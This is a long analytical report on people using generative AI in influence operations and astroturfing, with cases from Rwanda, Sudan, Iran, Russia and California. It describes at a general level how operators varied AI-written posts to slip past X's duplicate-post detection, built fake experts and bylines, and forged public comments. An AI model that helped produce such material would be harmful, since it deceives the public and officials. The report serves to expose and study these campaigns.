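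Not all of the network's 650,000 posts were a response to "Rwanda Classified". According to VOA's *AI helps expose AI-generated disinformation in Rwandan presidential campaign* (2024), 52% of the network's content concerned the conflict in Congo, 16% targeted Kagame's critics, and the rest advertised his achievements. One hashtag about a Congo-based militia hostile to Rwanda, #DisarmFDLR, accounted for more than 145,000 posts. A better measure of the flooding is the share of tweets containing #RwandaClassified that came from the network's 464 accounts, which Hervada reports was 44% in the days after publication.

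If one in ten of the other tweets under the hashtag contained some of the evidence, somebody who read ten tweets at random would have had a 65% chance of seeing it without the network and 44% with it. If half of the other tweets contained evidence, the chance would only have dropped from 99.9% to 96%. When people read tweets at random, accounts that write 44% of the posts can cut the chance by at most 44%. The effect could be larger if the accounts posted in bursts, or smaller if X ranked their tweets low. The posts may also have helped the hashtag to spread. People who read *Le Monde* or *Die Zeit*, which were among the investigation's partners, didn't need the hashtag to see the evidence.

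The evidence of AI writing is strong in this case. Some accounts posted the instructions they had given to ChatGPT along with its reply. One reply contained "50 content ideas for thanking RPF Inkotanyi", the ruling party, each with a hashtag at the end. OpenAI followed up on the Clemson research and banned the ChatGPT accounts behind the "theme and variations" election posts. The varied wording probably helped the network get past X's software, which can flag identical posts.

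People still did much of the work. They combined AI-made images with manual editing, for example to put the face of the opposition politician Victoire Ingabire on a militia fighter. Most messages went out during normal working hours, with fewer at weekends, which Africa Confidential takes as a sign that posting was part of a day job.

That pattern doesn't show who employed the people behind the posts. The Clemson researchers describe the network as aligned with Kagame's party, and OpenAI linked the ChatGPT accounts to "individuals in Rwanda" without naming an institution. It is reasonable to suspect official direction, because the messages served the government and it pays for image work elsewhere. But party activists or a contractor hoping for favour could have produced the same posts, and nobody has published evidence of an order or a payment.

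Evidence of the operation's effect is mixed. OpenAI found thousands of tweets from the operation it banned, and none had more than nine replies, likes or shares. Many had none, although some accounts posted hundreds of tweets an hour. Yet hashtags that the operation promoted were at times among the top ten trends on X in Rwanda. A hashtag can trend even if its posts get little engagement, because trending depends largely on how many accounts use a phrase at once. Other users were also posting the hashtags, so OpenAI could not attribute the trending to the operation.

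OpenAI's check concerned election hashtags such as #ToraKagame24 ("vote Kagame"), which promote a candidate, so it is weak evidence of whether fewer people found "Rwanda Classified". Wack told Hervada that the attack on the investigation was probably never meant to attract likes, and seemed designed to discredit the investigation and make the relevant information harder to find. If so, low engagement doesn't prove that the attack failed, but it doesn't suggest that it succeeded either, because an ignored post can make other information harder to find only if it appears above that information.

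Despite the bans, accounts from the network were posting again in early 2025, as M23 captured the Congolese city of Goma. They now used the hashtag #SanctionDRC to call for sanctions on Congo. The account that posted 40 tweets in 11 minutes used an altered photograph of an Algerian actress as its profile picture. Some tweets began with a number, evidently left over from a generated list. Others included images of South Africa's president sitting on piles of minerals, which the posters had made with Grok, X's own AI model.

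### Sudan, November 2025

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army since April 2023, captured the city of El Fasher in late October 2025 after a long siege. Satellite images showed deserted streets and suspected mass graves. British lawmakers heard that more than 60,000 people might have died. In February 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the RSF's conduct bore the "hallmarks of genocide". The army has also committed serious crimes in the war.

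A few days after the city fell, hashtags sympathetic to the RSF began trending on X in Sudan, the United Arab Emirates and other parts of the Middle East. In *Enabling Atrocity in the MENA and Sudan*, Jones (2026) analysed about 80,000 tweets that used six of these hashtags between 5 and 19 November. The tweets came from some 21,000 accounts, and Jones classed about 19,000 of these as probable bots, based on signs such as posting rates and creation dates.

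One of the six slogans, "Life Returns to El Fasher", came with pictures of open markets and children playing. The other five, such as "No to Starving Sudan, O Army" and "Al-Burhan's Army Rejects the Ceasefire", blamed the army, led by Abdel Fattah al-Burhan. Hardly any posts discussed abuses by the RSF. Jones compares the campaign to image repair, and in Benoit's terms it combined bolstering with shifting the blame.

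The accounts pushed one slogan for two or three days, then switched to another, with a similar number of posts each time. This suits a trending list, which features subjects that grow suddenly and drops them once growth stops. A single slogan posted steadily for two weeks would probably have trended once at most.

Flooding was also easier here than in Rwanda because there was less critical material to drown out. Journalists, aid organisations and United Nations investigators could not get into El Fasher, so the evidence was mostly satellite images and the accounts of people who had escaped. In the model, halving the number of critical items halves the filler a campaign needs. The likely targets were outsiders, since a Sudanese family with relatives in the city would search until they found news.

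The six hashtags together collected more than 91 million impressions. An impression is one display of a post on a screen, so one person can account for many. The total covers all six hashtags, not only "Life Returns to El Fasher", and includes posts by genuine users, who made up roughly a tenth of the accounts. It averages about 1,100 impressions for each of the 80,000 tweets, which is a lot for accounts that mostly interacted with nobody. The trending lists may explain the high average. Jones did not count how many posts about the massacre people saw before and during the campaign, so these figures don't show whether it drowned them out.

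These posts may have been written without generative AI. Jones lists "AI-assisted content scaling" among the methods of the 19,000 accounts but offers no leaked prompts or telltale wording from them, and repeating six slogans doesn't require a language model. The signs of AI writing come from a separate network of about 50 personas, active on X mostly in the second half of 2025.

These personas posted only about 30 original tweets a day, in Arabic and English, and spent much of their effort replying to journalists, influencers and ordinary users rather than flooding the platform. They blamed the army and the Muslim Brotherhood for Sudan's suffering and praised the United Arab Emirates for its humanitarian aid. Most of their other posts were about sport, marketing or enthusiasm for AI, presumably to make them look like real people. A reply under a journalist's post reaches readers who have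 already found the story, so it can dispute the evidence or distract from it but cannot keep them from seeing it.

In *Nobody Talks Like This*, Jones infers AI use from the posts' style. Different accounts repeated odd phrases such as "Brotherhood's Butler" and "Sudan bleeds" word for word, and the posts contained unnatural idioms and many em dashes. This evidence is weaker than the leaked prompts from Rwanda, because a person with a list of talking points could also repeat slogans. Still, the combination of these features makes a model likely.

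Nobody has established who ran either network. Both spread messages that favoured the RSF and spared the Emirates from criticism, and Jones saw the larger network's infrastructure being used to promote an Emirati-backed movement in southern Yemen. The accounts' apparent locations, which ranged from Switzerland to Costa Rica, were probably false and don't identify the operators. Jones concedes that such networks are hard to attribute definitively. Their shared political line could reflect a government's order, a contractor's sales pitch or a sympathiser's initiative.

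The 50 personas, including one named Mansoor "DesertMosaic" Al Hosani, collected about 137,000 impressions in three months, or around 50 for each original tweet. Many of the people they talked to called them bots, and X had removed most of the personas by the end of 2025.

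## Invented institutes, experts and news outlets

A campaign that needs more trust than the Sudan personas earned can use a false front, meaning an invented or disguised institute, news outlet or author that makes its message seem more credible. Propagandists and publicists built such fronts long before generative models, but the models make some of the work easier, especially writing English that an editor will accept.

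### From the sponsor to the newspaper

In 2026 the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida, ran a column warning Americans about the consequences of the war with Iran. Its named author, Ervin B. Hoskins, did not exist. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how the column got into the newspaper, drawing partly on Washington Post reporting.

1. The operators, who worked from Iran, usually drafted an article in English and had ChatGPT compare it with an outlet's submission guidelines, suggest changes and write the email to the editor.
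2. They signed this one as Hoskins, supposedly an American freelance writer, who had accounts on X, Facebook, Instagram and Threads.
3. PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the Star with material for years, passed the column on without knowing about the deception.
4. The Star's publisher, David Adlerstein, found the column thoughtful, trusted PeaceVoice and did not check who Hoskins was.

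Readers saw only the printed column, and anyone who quoted it could cite a Florida newspaper. Each placement also helps with the next pitch, because an editor who looks up the author finds earlier articles, a biography and several profiles that seem to confirm one another. PeaceVoice has since tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions, but such rules would not stop a human-written column by an invented author.

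Hiding the common origin of several articles matters because readers find a claim more believable when several sources seem to make it independently. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, and believes that an independent writer is twice as likely to make the claim if it is true than if it is false. After five articles by five such writers, the odds that the claim is true are 2⁵ = 32 to 1, or about 97%. But if one sponsor commissioned all five and would have done so whether or not the claim was true, the articles are no evidence, and the reader's estimate should stay at 50%. As Mina points out, the claim may still be true, because the deception may concern only who is making it.

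### The International Burke Institute

The website that mentioned a "Svetofor coalition" belonged to the International Burke Institute, a front that OpenAI exposed in August 2026. The site, registered in February 2025, stayed empty until that autumn. It then presented an "expert community" with a street address in Israel and listed the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the linguist Noam Chomsky among its experts.

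Several people listed as the institute's experts had nothing to do with it. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*) that she had no association with the institute, although its site offered one of her real articles for download. Two other listed experts, Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, died before the institute existed. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the list also included at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, none of whom had heard of the institute. The website also named UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied.

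OpenAI checked a sample of 36 articles linked to the listed experts and found that 34 were copies of texts published elsewhere. Some were years old and others had the wrong author. An article on migration by three researchers at the Migration Policy Institute appeared under the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science. One of the three is Kate Hooper, so somebody probably confused the two names. After OpenAI published its findings, the site changed the name to Hooper's.

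Copied scholarship helps an invented institute look credible, since a visitor who checks a paragraph will find little wrong with it. The institute's own material consisted of a "sovereignty index" and country reports that favoured Russia and were typically harsh about Western governments. One report compared France to a safe whose contents President Macron was selling off. Another ranked the United States first in the world for sovereignty, then accused President Trump of giving some of it away on a visit to Beijing. The index presents opinions as numbers, which a journalist or chatbot can quote without the accompanying polemic.

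The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site, and told the model to hide any linguistic sign that they were Russian. OpenAI's models did not produce the articles or the country reports. Some posts went out under the institute's name, others under the names of apparently ordinary users who did little except share its articles. The operators also generated replies to real writers on Substack, a newsletter platform, usually asking them to follow the institute. Brandt reports that Meta found the operators had also tried to plant papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites.

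It is still unknown who ordered the operation. A few real people in Israel seem to have represented the institute in interviews and at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. In an unsigned statement, the institute denied the allegations and argued that a third party's use of its publications doesn't prove cooperation or funding. That is true, but it doesn't explain the copied articles or the dead experts.

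The case comes fairly close to reputation laundering, because the front flattered Russia's government, which had invaded a neighbour, and the people promoting it hid where they were. But OpenAI names no sponsor, and much of the material attacked other countries without trying to improve Russia's image.

### Seven writers and a research centre

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, calls the operation behind Hoskins "Bogus Bylines" and the Russian campaign in Latin America "Dark Clark". Both show how a front gets its material to people who do not know who made it.

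Hoskins was one of seven invented writers, most of them supposedly American. ChatGPT wrote the professional biography of another, Michael Harrison, who also had a page on the blogging site Medium. Transparency information on Hoskins's social media accounts pointed to activity in Iran, and Meta removed the Instagram account in August.

The seven writers published almost 100 articles between July 2025 and October 2026, including republished copies. That is six or seven a month in total, very little compared with the network that posted 650,000 messages in support of Rwanda's government. Each article had to suit a particular editor, which limited the writers' pace even when using ChatGPT to polish the text.

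The total of almost 100 includes articles that an editor chose and at least a few that no editor had to approve. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) cites an NBC News count of at least 21 articles by four of the invented writers in Middle East Monitor, a British publication that has since taken down their author pages. Hoskins also appeared on the American site Daily Kos, but in its community section, where anyone can sign up and post without staff review.

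An earlier Iranian operation had less access to the readers of outlets it did not run. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) traced the operation's long articles to five websites, some of which Microsoft had already reported as part of it. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write text that legitimate outlets would publish. OpenAI thought the Bogus Bylines activity looked like the work of a commercial contractor but could not identify one.

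A model can also help an operator pose as a real person. Mina describes a case that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026. An operator gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate the activist's writing. The people who then received messages did not know they were talking to an impersonator.

Dark Clark used a fake think tank, the Social Research Center, which the operators apparently controlled through a persona named "Mia Clark". Antoniuk writes that the center presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Its unwitting local staff seem to have written much of the material, which made it harder to expose than the Burke Institute, whose copied articles anyone could trace by searching for a sentence. OpenAI saw signs of a link to a Russian organisation,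 "Politology" or "La Compania", reportedly a successor to the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations, but did not formally attribute the campaign.

The operators claimed that in May 2026 they emailed schools in Lima from an address that appeared to belong to the regional education authority. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. At least one such event took place, according to the Peruvian outlet *Extra*. A Polish news report covered the event, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

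A Peruvian school did hold the event, journalists reported it, and the politician was presumably angry, so a fact-checker would have confirmed that the event took place. Only the email was fake, and it misrepresented who was asking for the event. The operators' own reports are unreliable, but in this case OpenAI found news stories that matched their account.

Bogus Bylines mostly criticised American military action and Dark Clark mostly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, so neither is an example of reputation laundering. A launderer could use the same method to send out articles praising a client, though perhaps with less success, because editors may be more suspicious of a freelancer who admires an oil company than of one who opposes a war.

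### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo devised and the Brookings Institution published in 2020. The six-category scale measures how far an operation has spread from the accounts that started it, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

| Category | How far the operation has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform and one community | A campaign on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised |
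| 2 | Several platforms but no new communities, or several communities on one platform | Bogus Bylines: social media comments |
| 3 | Several platforms, with real users outside the original community taking it up | International Burke Institute (low end) |
| 4 | Beyond social media, into established news outlets | Bogus Bylines: articles |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | Dark Clark |
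| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None that OpenAI has disrupted |

The Category 1 example comes from OpenAI's report on a campaign against the company. Dark Clark is the first Category 5 operation that OpenAI has disrupted.

Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI found that, of the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that placed content in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. If "further" means a higher category, this is partly true by definition, because an article in an established outlet puts an operation in Category 4 even if hardly anyone reads it.

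The comparison within Bogus Bylines is better evidence, because the same operators wrote both articles and comments on largely the same subjects. Hardly anybody reacted to the comments, while the articles ran in outlets that had their own audiences, and some of those outlets promoted the articles on social media. However, not all of an outlet's followers read a given article, and the operators probably put more care into an article than into a batch of comments.

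A false front can also mislead people who rate influence operations. In 2024 OpenAI put an operation it called "Stop News" in Category 3, largely because it seemed to have "information partnerships" with British websites. Viginum, the French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional, as OpenAI acknowledged. The Category 5 rating for Dark Clark depends heavily on the reaction of one politician, who might have said something similar about Bandera anyway.

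The scale is a poor guide to whether reputation laundering has worked. A launderer may need to satisfy only one reader, such as a bank employee who looks up a client's name before opening an account. If that reader finds an admiring profile and stops looking, the front has worked, even though the operation is still in Category 1.

### Coverage for sale

Some businesses sell this kind of credibility openly. In *Fake Forbes websites and the PR agency offering guaranteed coverage*, Waugh (2026) investigated the websites Forbes LA and Forbes Liechtenstein for Press Gazette, a British trade publication about journalism. Forbes confirmed that both are fakes and is taking action against them. The sites publish dozens of stories a day, many of which promote particular companies, under the names of contributors whom Press Gazette found extremely difficult to trace. One detection tool rated an article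 by "Liam Redmond" as entirely AI-generated, and another classified the portrait of "Harriet Caldwell", supposedly an experienced news editor, as artificial, though such tools make mistakes.

A representative of Baden Bower, a public relations agency, appeared to offer Press Gazette guaranteed placement on Forbes LA for a fee. Forbes Liechtenstein published an article praising Baden Bower, in which the agency's leader cited its Global Recognition Award as proof of its quality. Press Gazette found that the agency appears to be connected to both the fake sites and the awards. If so, neither the award nor the magazine is independent of the agency.

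The seller of such coverage doesn't have to persuade an editor, because the stolen name gives the coverage the credibility that Adlerstein's newspaper gave Hoskins. Some buyers may believe they are paying for a place in the real Forbes. If a company has no wrongdoing to hide, the coverage is deceptive advertising rather than laundering.

A Florida case comes closer to laundering. Payne (2026), in *The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’*, investigated the South Florida Standard, which ran three stories a day. AI had created all its staff, including the editor-in-chief, "Sofia Delgado", a bilingual mother of two from Hialeah. The site took articles from real news outlets, rewrote them with AI and published them under the invented names. The administrators said they had not intended to plagiarise.

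Most of these reporters had almost no presence outside the site, but WLRN (2026), a public radio station in Miami, notes that two had the same names as people accused or convicted of fraud or conspiracy. Mediaite's *Florida News Site Shuts Down After Getting Busted for Fake AI Reporters* reports that Payne's investigation found three supposed local news sites with the same source code, and that at least nine of their "reporters" shared names with people accused or convicted of those crimes.

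The investigation also found connections between the sites and The Discoverability Company, a Philadelphia reputation management firm that helps clients bury unwanted search results. Its founder, Drew Chapin, is a former start-up chief executive who pleaded guilty to defrauding investors. After the reporters began asking questions, the South Florida Standard's administrators removed the staff biographies and then took the site offline.

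The names may have been matched so that someone who searches for a person with a fraud conviction finds a journalist's biography and a page of bylines instead of the court case. Jeffrey Epstein's consultants promoted real people who shared his name, and a generative model can invent a namesake when no suitable real one exists.

Payne's team documented the invented staff, the recycled articles and the matching names. These findings don't establish that any of the nine people paid for an invented namesake or knew about one. A common name will match somebody accused of fraud by chance, so the strength of the evidence depends on how unusual the names are and how many reporters the sites listed. No public investigation appears to have shown that a client with proven wrongdoing paid for an AI-made front of this kind.

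Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) argues that fake news sites are unlikely to have much influence on public opinion, because making one convincing takes the human work that AI was supposed to save. This is a good reason to doubt that they work as propaganda, and the small audiences of many exposed operations support it. It matters less for a site meant to bury a court case, because such a site has to appear in the search results for one person's name and may not need regular readers.

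## Manufactured public support for companies

A company whose products or projects cause harm may gain more from the apparent support of ordinary people than from the borrowed authority of journalists and scholars, because officials often take the number of letters they receive as a measure of public opinion. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, explains in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that contacting the government takes some effort, so a letter suggests that the writer cares. If software does all the work, officials lose that signal, though they may not notice.

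Counting letters is also becoming easier. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative model to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. A campaign can inflate such a tally without offering any new arguments.

Apparent public support also makes a harm look like one side of a dispute. Suppose a regulator estimates that a product kills people. Thousands of letters objecting to the cost of the remedy don't refute the estimate, which would take expertise, but they still give journalists two sides to report on, and the manufacturer doesn't have to appear publicly.

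Before generative models, companies manufactured public support by paying people. In 2017 the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach were deciding whether to require electric trucks or also accept natural gas ones. Floodlight's *They fought for clean air* found that a firm working for a natural gas supplier had organised at least 20 local residents to speak up for gas trucks. Some earned $20 an hour, and two had answered an advertisement for an "environmental fellowship". Officials approved a plan that allowed gas trucks, citing community support as a factor. The supplier said it hadn't known that the firm paid residents.

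### The vote on gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. After almost two years of work, its staff proposed two rules to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the rules set targets for heat pumps to make up 30% of sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and would have charged manufacturers $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. The district estimated that the rules would cut smog-forming nitrogen oxides by six tons a day and save about 2,500 lives.

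Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) notes that opponents of the rules, including the utility Southern California Gas, wrongly portrayed them as a ban. People could still have bought gas heaters.

Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick to organise opposition to the rules. CiviClick, a Washington company that sells software for letter-writing campaigns, has billed itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The district then received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, although an agenda item usually draws fewer than ten comments. In June 2025 the board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

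A Los Angeles Times investigation made CiviClick's role public in February 2026. It also ran in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The district's cybersecurity team had already become suspicious and contacted some of the people named on the emails. According to Takemura, staff wrote to 172 people and five answered. Two confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three knew nothing about it.

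Klink has not said who paid for the campaign. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of Southern California Gas. That connection makes the utility an obvious suspect, but it isn't evidence that the utility paid. The case is also not reputation laundering, because selling gas heaters is legal and the district's figures show harm rather than wrongdoing. If the campaign was paid for and presented as spontaneous opposition, it was astroturfing.

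### Did software write the letters?

Nobody has established that AI wrote the emails. Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, denied using AI tools in this campaign, both to the Los Angeles Times and to Takemura. CiviClick says it uses AI to help real people personalise their letters. According to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), the platform asks users how an issue would affect them, such as what a tax increase would do to their budget, and tailors an email to their answers.

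The company's marketing gives some reason for doubt. Futurism quotes the company's advertisements for an "AI powered automatic message generator" and "auto-randomizing" messages. In a sponsored Campaigns and Elections interview, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, Clevinger contrasted the campaign's "personalized 1-to-1 messages" with the standard form letters of other platforms. A program can vary letters without a language model, though, by choosing among prewritten phrases.

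The district found the emails' language patterns and metadata suspect but did not conclude that AI had written the emails. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. That mistake could have come from an AI model or from a person pasting the wrong name into a template.

Many accounts of the case omit the doubt about whether AI wrote the emails. A group of local government associations, for example, told California legislators that a consultant had used AI tools to generate the 20,000 emails. The documented facts are only that CiviClick's platform generated the messages and that CiviClick sells AI features.

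### Did the named people agree?

Whether the named sender agreed to an email matters more than whether AI wrote it, because an email sent without consent is forged either way. Of the 172 people asked about emails sent in their names, five answered, and three of them denied sending the emails. Five answers are too few to show how many of the other emails were forged. The share of forged emails among the 172 could be anywhere from under 2%, if everyone who didn't answer had sent theirs, to 99%, if none of them had.

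The people who answered may also be unrepresentative. People who learn of a letter they never wrote may be more likely to reply than people who did write one, because they have a reason to complain. Others may have forgotten, or taken the district's message for a scam. The district would need about 100 answers to estimate the false share to within ten percentage points. At the same response rate, it would have to write to about 3,400 people, and the results could still be skewed by who chose to answer. Repeatedly phoning a small random sample would probably teach the district more.

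A Sierra Club campaigner also reached four people on the list, according to QOSHE, and all four said they hadn't sent emails. The Sierra Club supported the rules, so it is an interested party, but a prosecutor could easily check the denials.

CiviClick denies sending any email without consent, but its own figures don't show whether that is true. Clevinger said the campaign contacted more than half a million people from a database of advocates, which works out at one message for every 25 people. That is a believable rate for people who had supported similar causes. Klink said the campaign had two rounds, because the district amended the rules halfway through, and that the second produced three times as many emails as the first. Some people may have written twice, so the number of emails may overstate the number of opponents even if every email was genuine.

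The evidence from the San Francisco Bay Area is stronger because there were fewer emails to check. A group called the Common Sense Coalition emailed the board of the regional air district through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI features. The coalition is backed by a business association whose members include Chevron and Phillips 66, according to the Sierra Club (2026). CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* reports that a watchdog obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request, and that the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten of them (12%) were sent without the named person's consent. The Chronicle's headline, *'This was forged'*, quotes one resident.

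The emails asked the district to study the economic effects of its rules, which the law already requires it to do. They went straight to board members, so other residents could not see or answer them. Here, too, nobody has shown that AI wrote the text.

The dispute in North Carolina was about what people had agreed to. Williams, a pipeline company, wanted to lay 24 miles of new gas pipe through Forsyth County and its neighbours. In July 2025 the county's seven commissioners began receiving near-identical emails of support, between 1,000 and 1,500 by one commissioner's count. One came from the address "sexdemon@mocospace.com". *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* (Soraghan, 2025) reports that two commissioners wrote back and heard from constituents who hadn't sent the emails and didn't know what they were about.

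Williams said that residents had sent the messages themselves from a web page, where they could check the draft first. But its representative Mike Atchie told the commissioners that people opted in "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure". If so, a person who had once expressed support for reliable energy might find their name on a letter about a specific pipeline.

CiviClick had also delivered these emails. Clevinger told Soraghan "We're a conduit" and said the company doesn't run campaigns for anyone. But in the sponsored interview about California, Clevinger had described "meticulous planning and execution" by the company. CiviClick may have provided different services to the two clients, but who is responsible for obtaining consent depends on its role.

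### Did the letters change the vote?

In California, people inside the air district told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said in the sponsored interview that CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference", but that interview was an advertisement for CiviClick and, like the reports that propagandists write for their bosses, is weak evidence.

The emails may have affected the outcome, since one changed vote would have produced a tie and two would have passed the rules. But the board was also under other pressure. A federal prosecutor appointed under President Trump had warned its members that any ban or penalty on gas appliances would face a legal challenge. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. Southern California Gas and its allies had organised some of that opposition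 by encouraging mayors to write letters and pass resolutions. About 250 people joined the board's meeting, and many of the opponents there worried about the cost.

Supporters of the rules also organised. Government Technology lists California Environmental Voters and the Coalition for Clean Air among the backers, and some people at the meeting held signs reading "Clean Air Saves Lives".

The emails in Forsyth County probably did more harm than good to Williams, the company that wanted them. Dan Besse, a Democratic commissioner, had doubted that a majority of the seven commissioners would vote against the pipeline. In August 2025 all seven, four of them Republicans, asked federal regulators to deny a permit unless Williams resolved their concerns. Carolina Political Review's *A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement. It backfired* (2025) quotes the Republican chairman,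 Don Martin, who said the emails "struck people as dishonest" and made them wonder what else the company said was untrue. The emails were not the only reason, as the resolution also cited safety, the environment and electricity prices.

The commissioners discovered the problem when they replied to the emails. Replying is practical with a thousand emails from a single county, but hardly with 20,000 from a region of 17 million people. In California, the denials became public eight months after the vote.

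Forsyth County is also the closest of these cases to reputation laundering, because Williams had a poor safety record to offset. Carolina Political Review reports that regulators have fined Williams and its pipeline subsidiary Transco more than $3.4 million since 2008 for accidents and failures to follow safety procedures. The emails referred to "clean and affordable" energy.

### The net neutrality comments of 2017

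The largest known case of forged public comments was carried out without a generative model. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, asked the public about repealing net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. It received 22 million comments, about 18 million of which investigators later found to be fake, according to QOSHE. Half a million came from Russian email addresses.

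New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, reported in 2021 that the largest broadband companies had funded a $4.2 million campaign, through an industry group, that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments supporting the repeal of net neutrality rules. The group wanted to give the FCC's chairman political cover for a decision he already favoured. It used lead generators, firms that collect people's details for marketers, to recruit real supporters with offers such as gift cards. Instead, the firms largely made up the consent and used real people's names without asking. James fined several of them. The investigation found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the forgery.

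A college student who wanted to keep net neutrality used automated software to submit another 7.7 million comments under invented names. In a simple count, these would have cancelled out most of the industry's comments. The FCC voted for repeal in December 2017, and there is little reason to think the fake comments decided the vote.

The industry's campaign paid about 50 cents for each fake comment. At the token price assumed earlier, a model could write a 200-token letter for a fifth of a cent, but cheaper writing would have saved the campaign almost nothing because it was paying for names and for consent that turned out not to exist. AI helps a forger mainly by wording each letter differently, which makes the letters harder to match with one another. According to Carolina Political Review, CiviClick claims that legislators' staff are 86% less likely to flag its AI-generated messages as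 form letters.

### What the law allows

Helping supporters write to officials is legal, and campaigns have long done it. Environmental groups do it too. Earthjustice's *Tell Bay Area air regulators to protect home appliance rules* invites readers to send a letter defending rules much like those that failed in Los Angeles. Martin, the Forsyth County chairman, had seen campaigns in which people signed prewritten letters, but he had not seen people reply that they had never written.

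AI can make such help more useful, especially for people with disabilities or little time. In Britain, a service called Objector scans planning applications for grounds to object and writes letters for real people who oppose them. Its founders built it after spending hundreds of hours opposing the conversion of a building near their home.

Cabaldon introduced California's SB 1159 the day after the Los Angeles Times published its investigation, and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), forbids anyone to knowingly use AI "to falsely represent that a natural person" contacted a government agency. It also denies AI systems the right to comment or request records under several state laws. People may still use AI for their own letters, provided they don't send many more than an ordinary person would.

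The new ban might not have covered the case that inspired it. If Clevinger's denial is true and no AI was involved, the ban would not cover forged emails from CiviClick's platform, nor would it cover comments typed by hand. The section also names no penalty. Other laws on fraud or identity theft might apply, but an older California law on bots offers little help because it covers only deception meant to sell something or influence an election.

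The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis written before the Assembly's vote, records objections from two civil liberties groups. Oakland Privacy pointed out that people may comment at some public meetings under an alias, so officials trying to verify that a comment came from a human may have to invade the commenter's privacy. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could ignore an inconvenient person by calling them a machine. The committee's amendments protected people who use AI for their own letters, but agencies may still use AI-detection software, which cannot determine whether the person named on a comment consented to it.

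The law also does not cover letters from real people whom a company recruited without disclosing its role. The signatures are genuine, but officials may mistake a paid campaign for a spontaneous one. In 2017, the Port of Los Angeles asked speakers to say whether anyone was paying them, but answering was voluntary. Requiring campaigns to name their funder would address this problem more directly than a ban on AI.

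Criminal investigations could answer some of the open questions about consent and payment. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that 22 state and local officials asked California's Attorney General and four district attorneys to investigate the Los Angeles and Bay Area campaigns. As of mid-March 2026, no formal investigation had begun, and the air district was considering a secure comment portal and a more aggressive check of the emails it had received.

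Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club told Planning Magazine that fake comments make all comments less credible, and that safeguards against them discourage people from commenting at all. The 250 people who joined the Los Angeles meeting included genuine opponents of the rules, and suspicion about the emails makes those opponents easier to dismiss.

### Product reviews

Fake reviews make a product look better liked than it is, much as forged letters exaggerate public support for a policy. If 20 customers give a faulty heater one star each, 60 invented five-star reviews raise its average rating to four stars. The complaints remain on the page, but shoppers who look only at the average will miss them.

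Estimates of how common such reviews are depend on imperfect detectors. The Transparency Company, which sells software for spotting fake reviews, examined 73 million American reviews of home, legal and medical services in 2024. It judged about 14% of them likely to be fake and classified 2.3 million, or 3%, as partly or wholly AI-written. The AI-written group may include reviews by honest customers who asked a chatbot to tidy up their wording.

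The rules on reviews are stricter than those on public comments, and they apply whether or not AI wrote the review. Since October 2024 a Federal Trade Commission rule has banned American businesses from buying, selling or posting reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product. Britain banned fake reviews in April 2025 and gave its competition regulator the power to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

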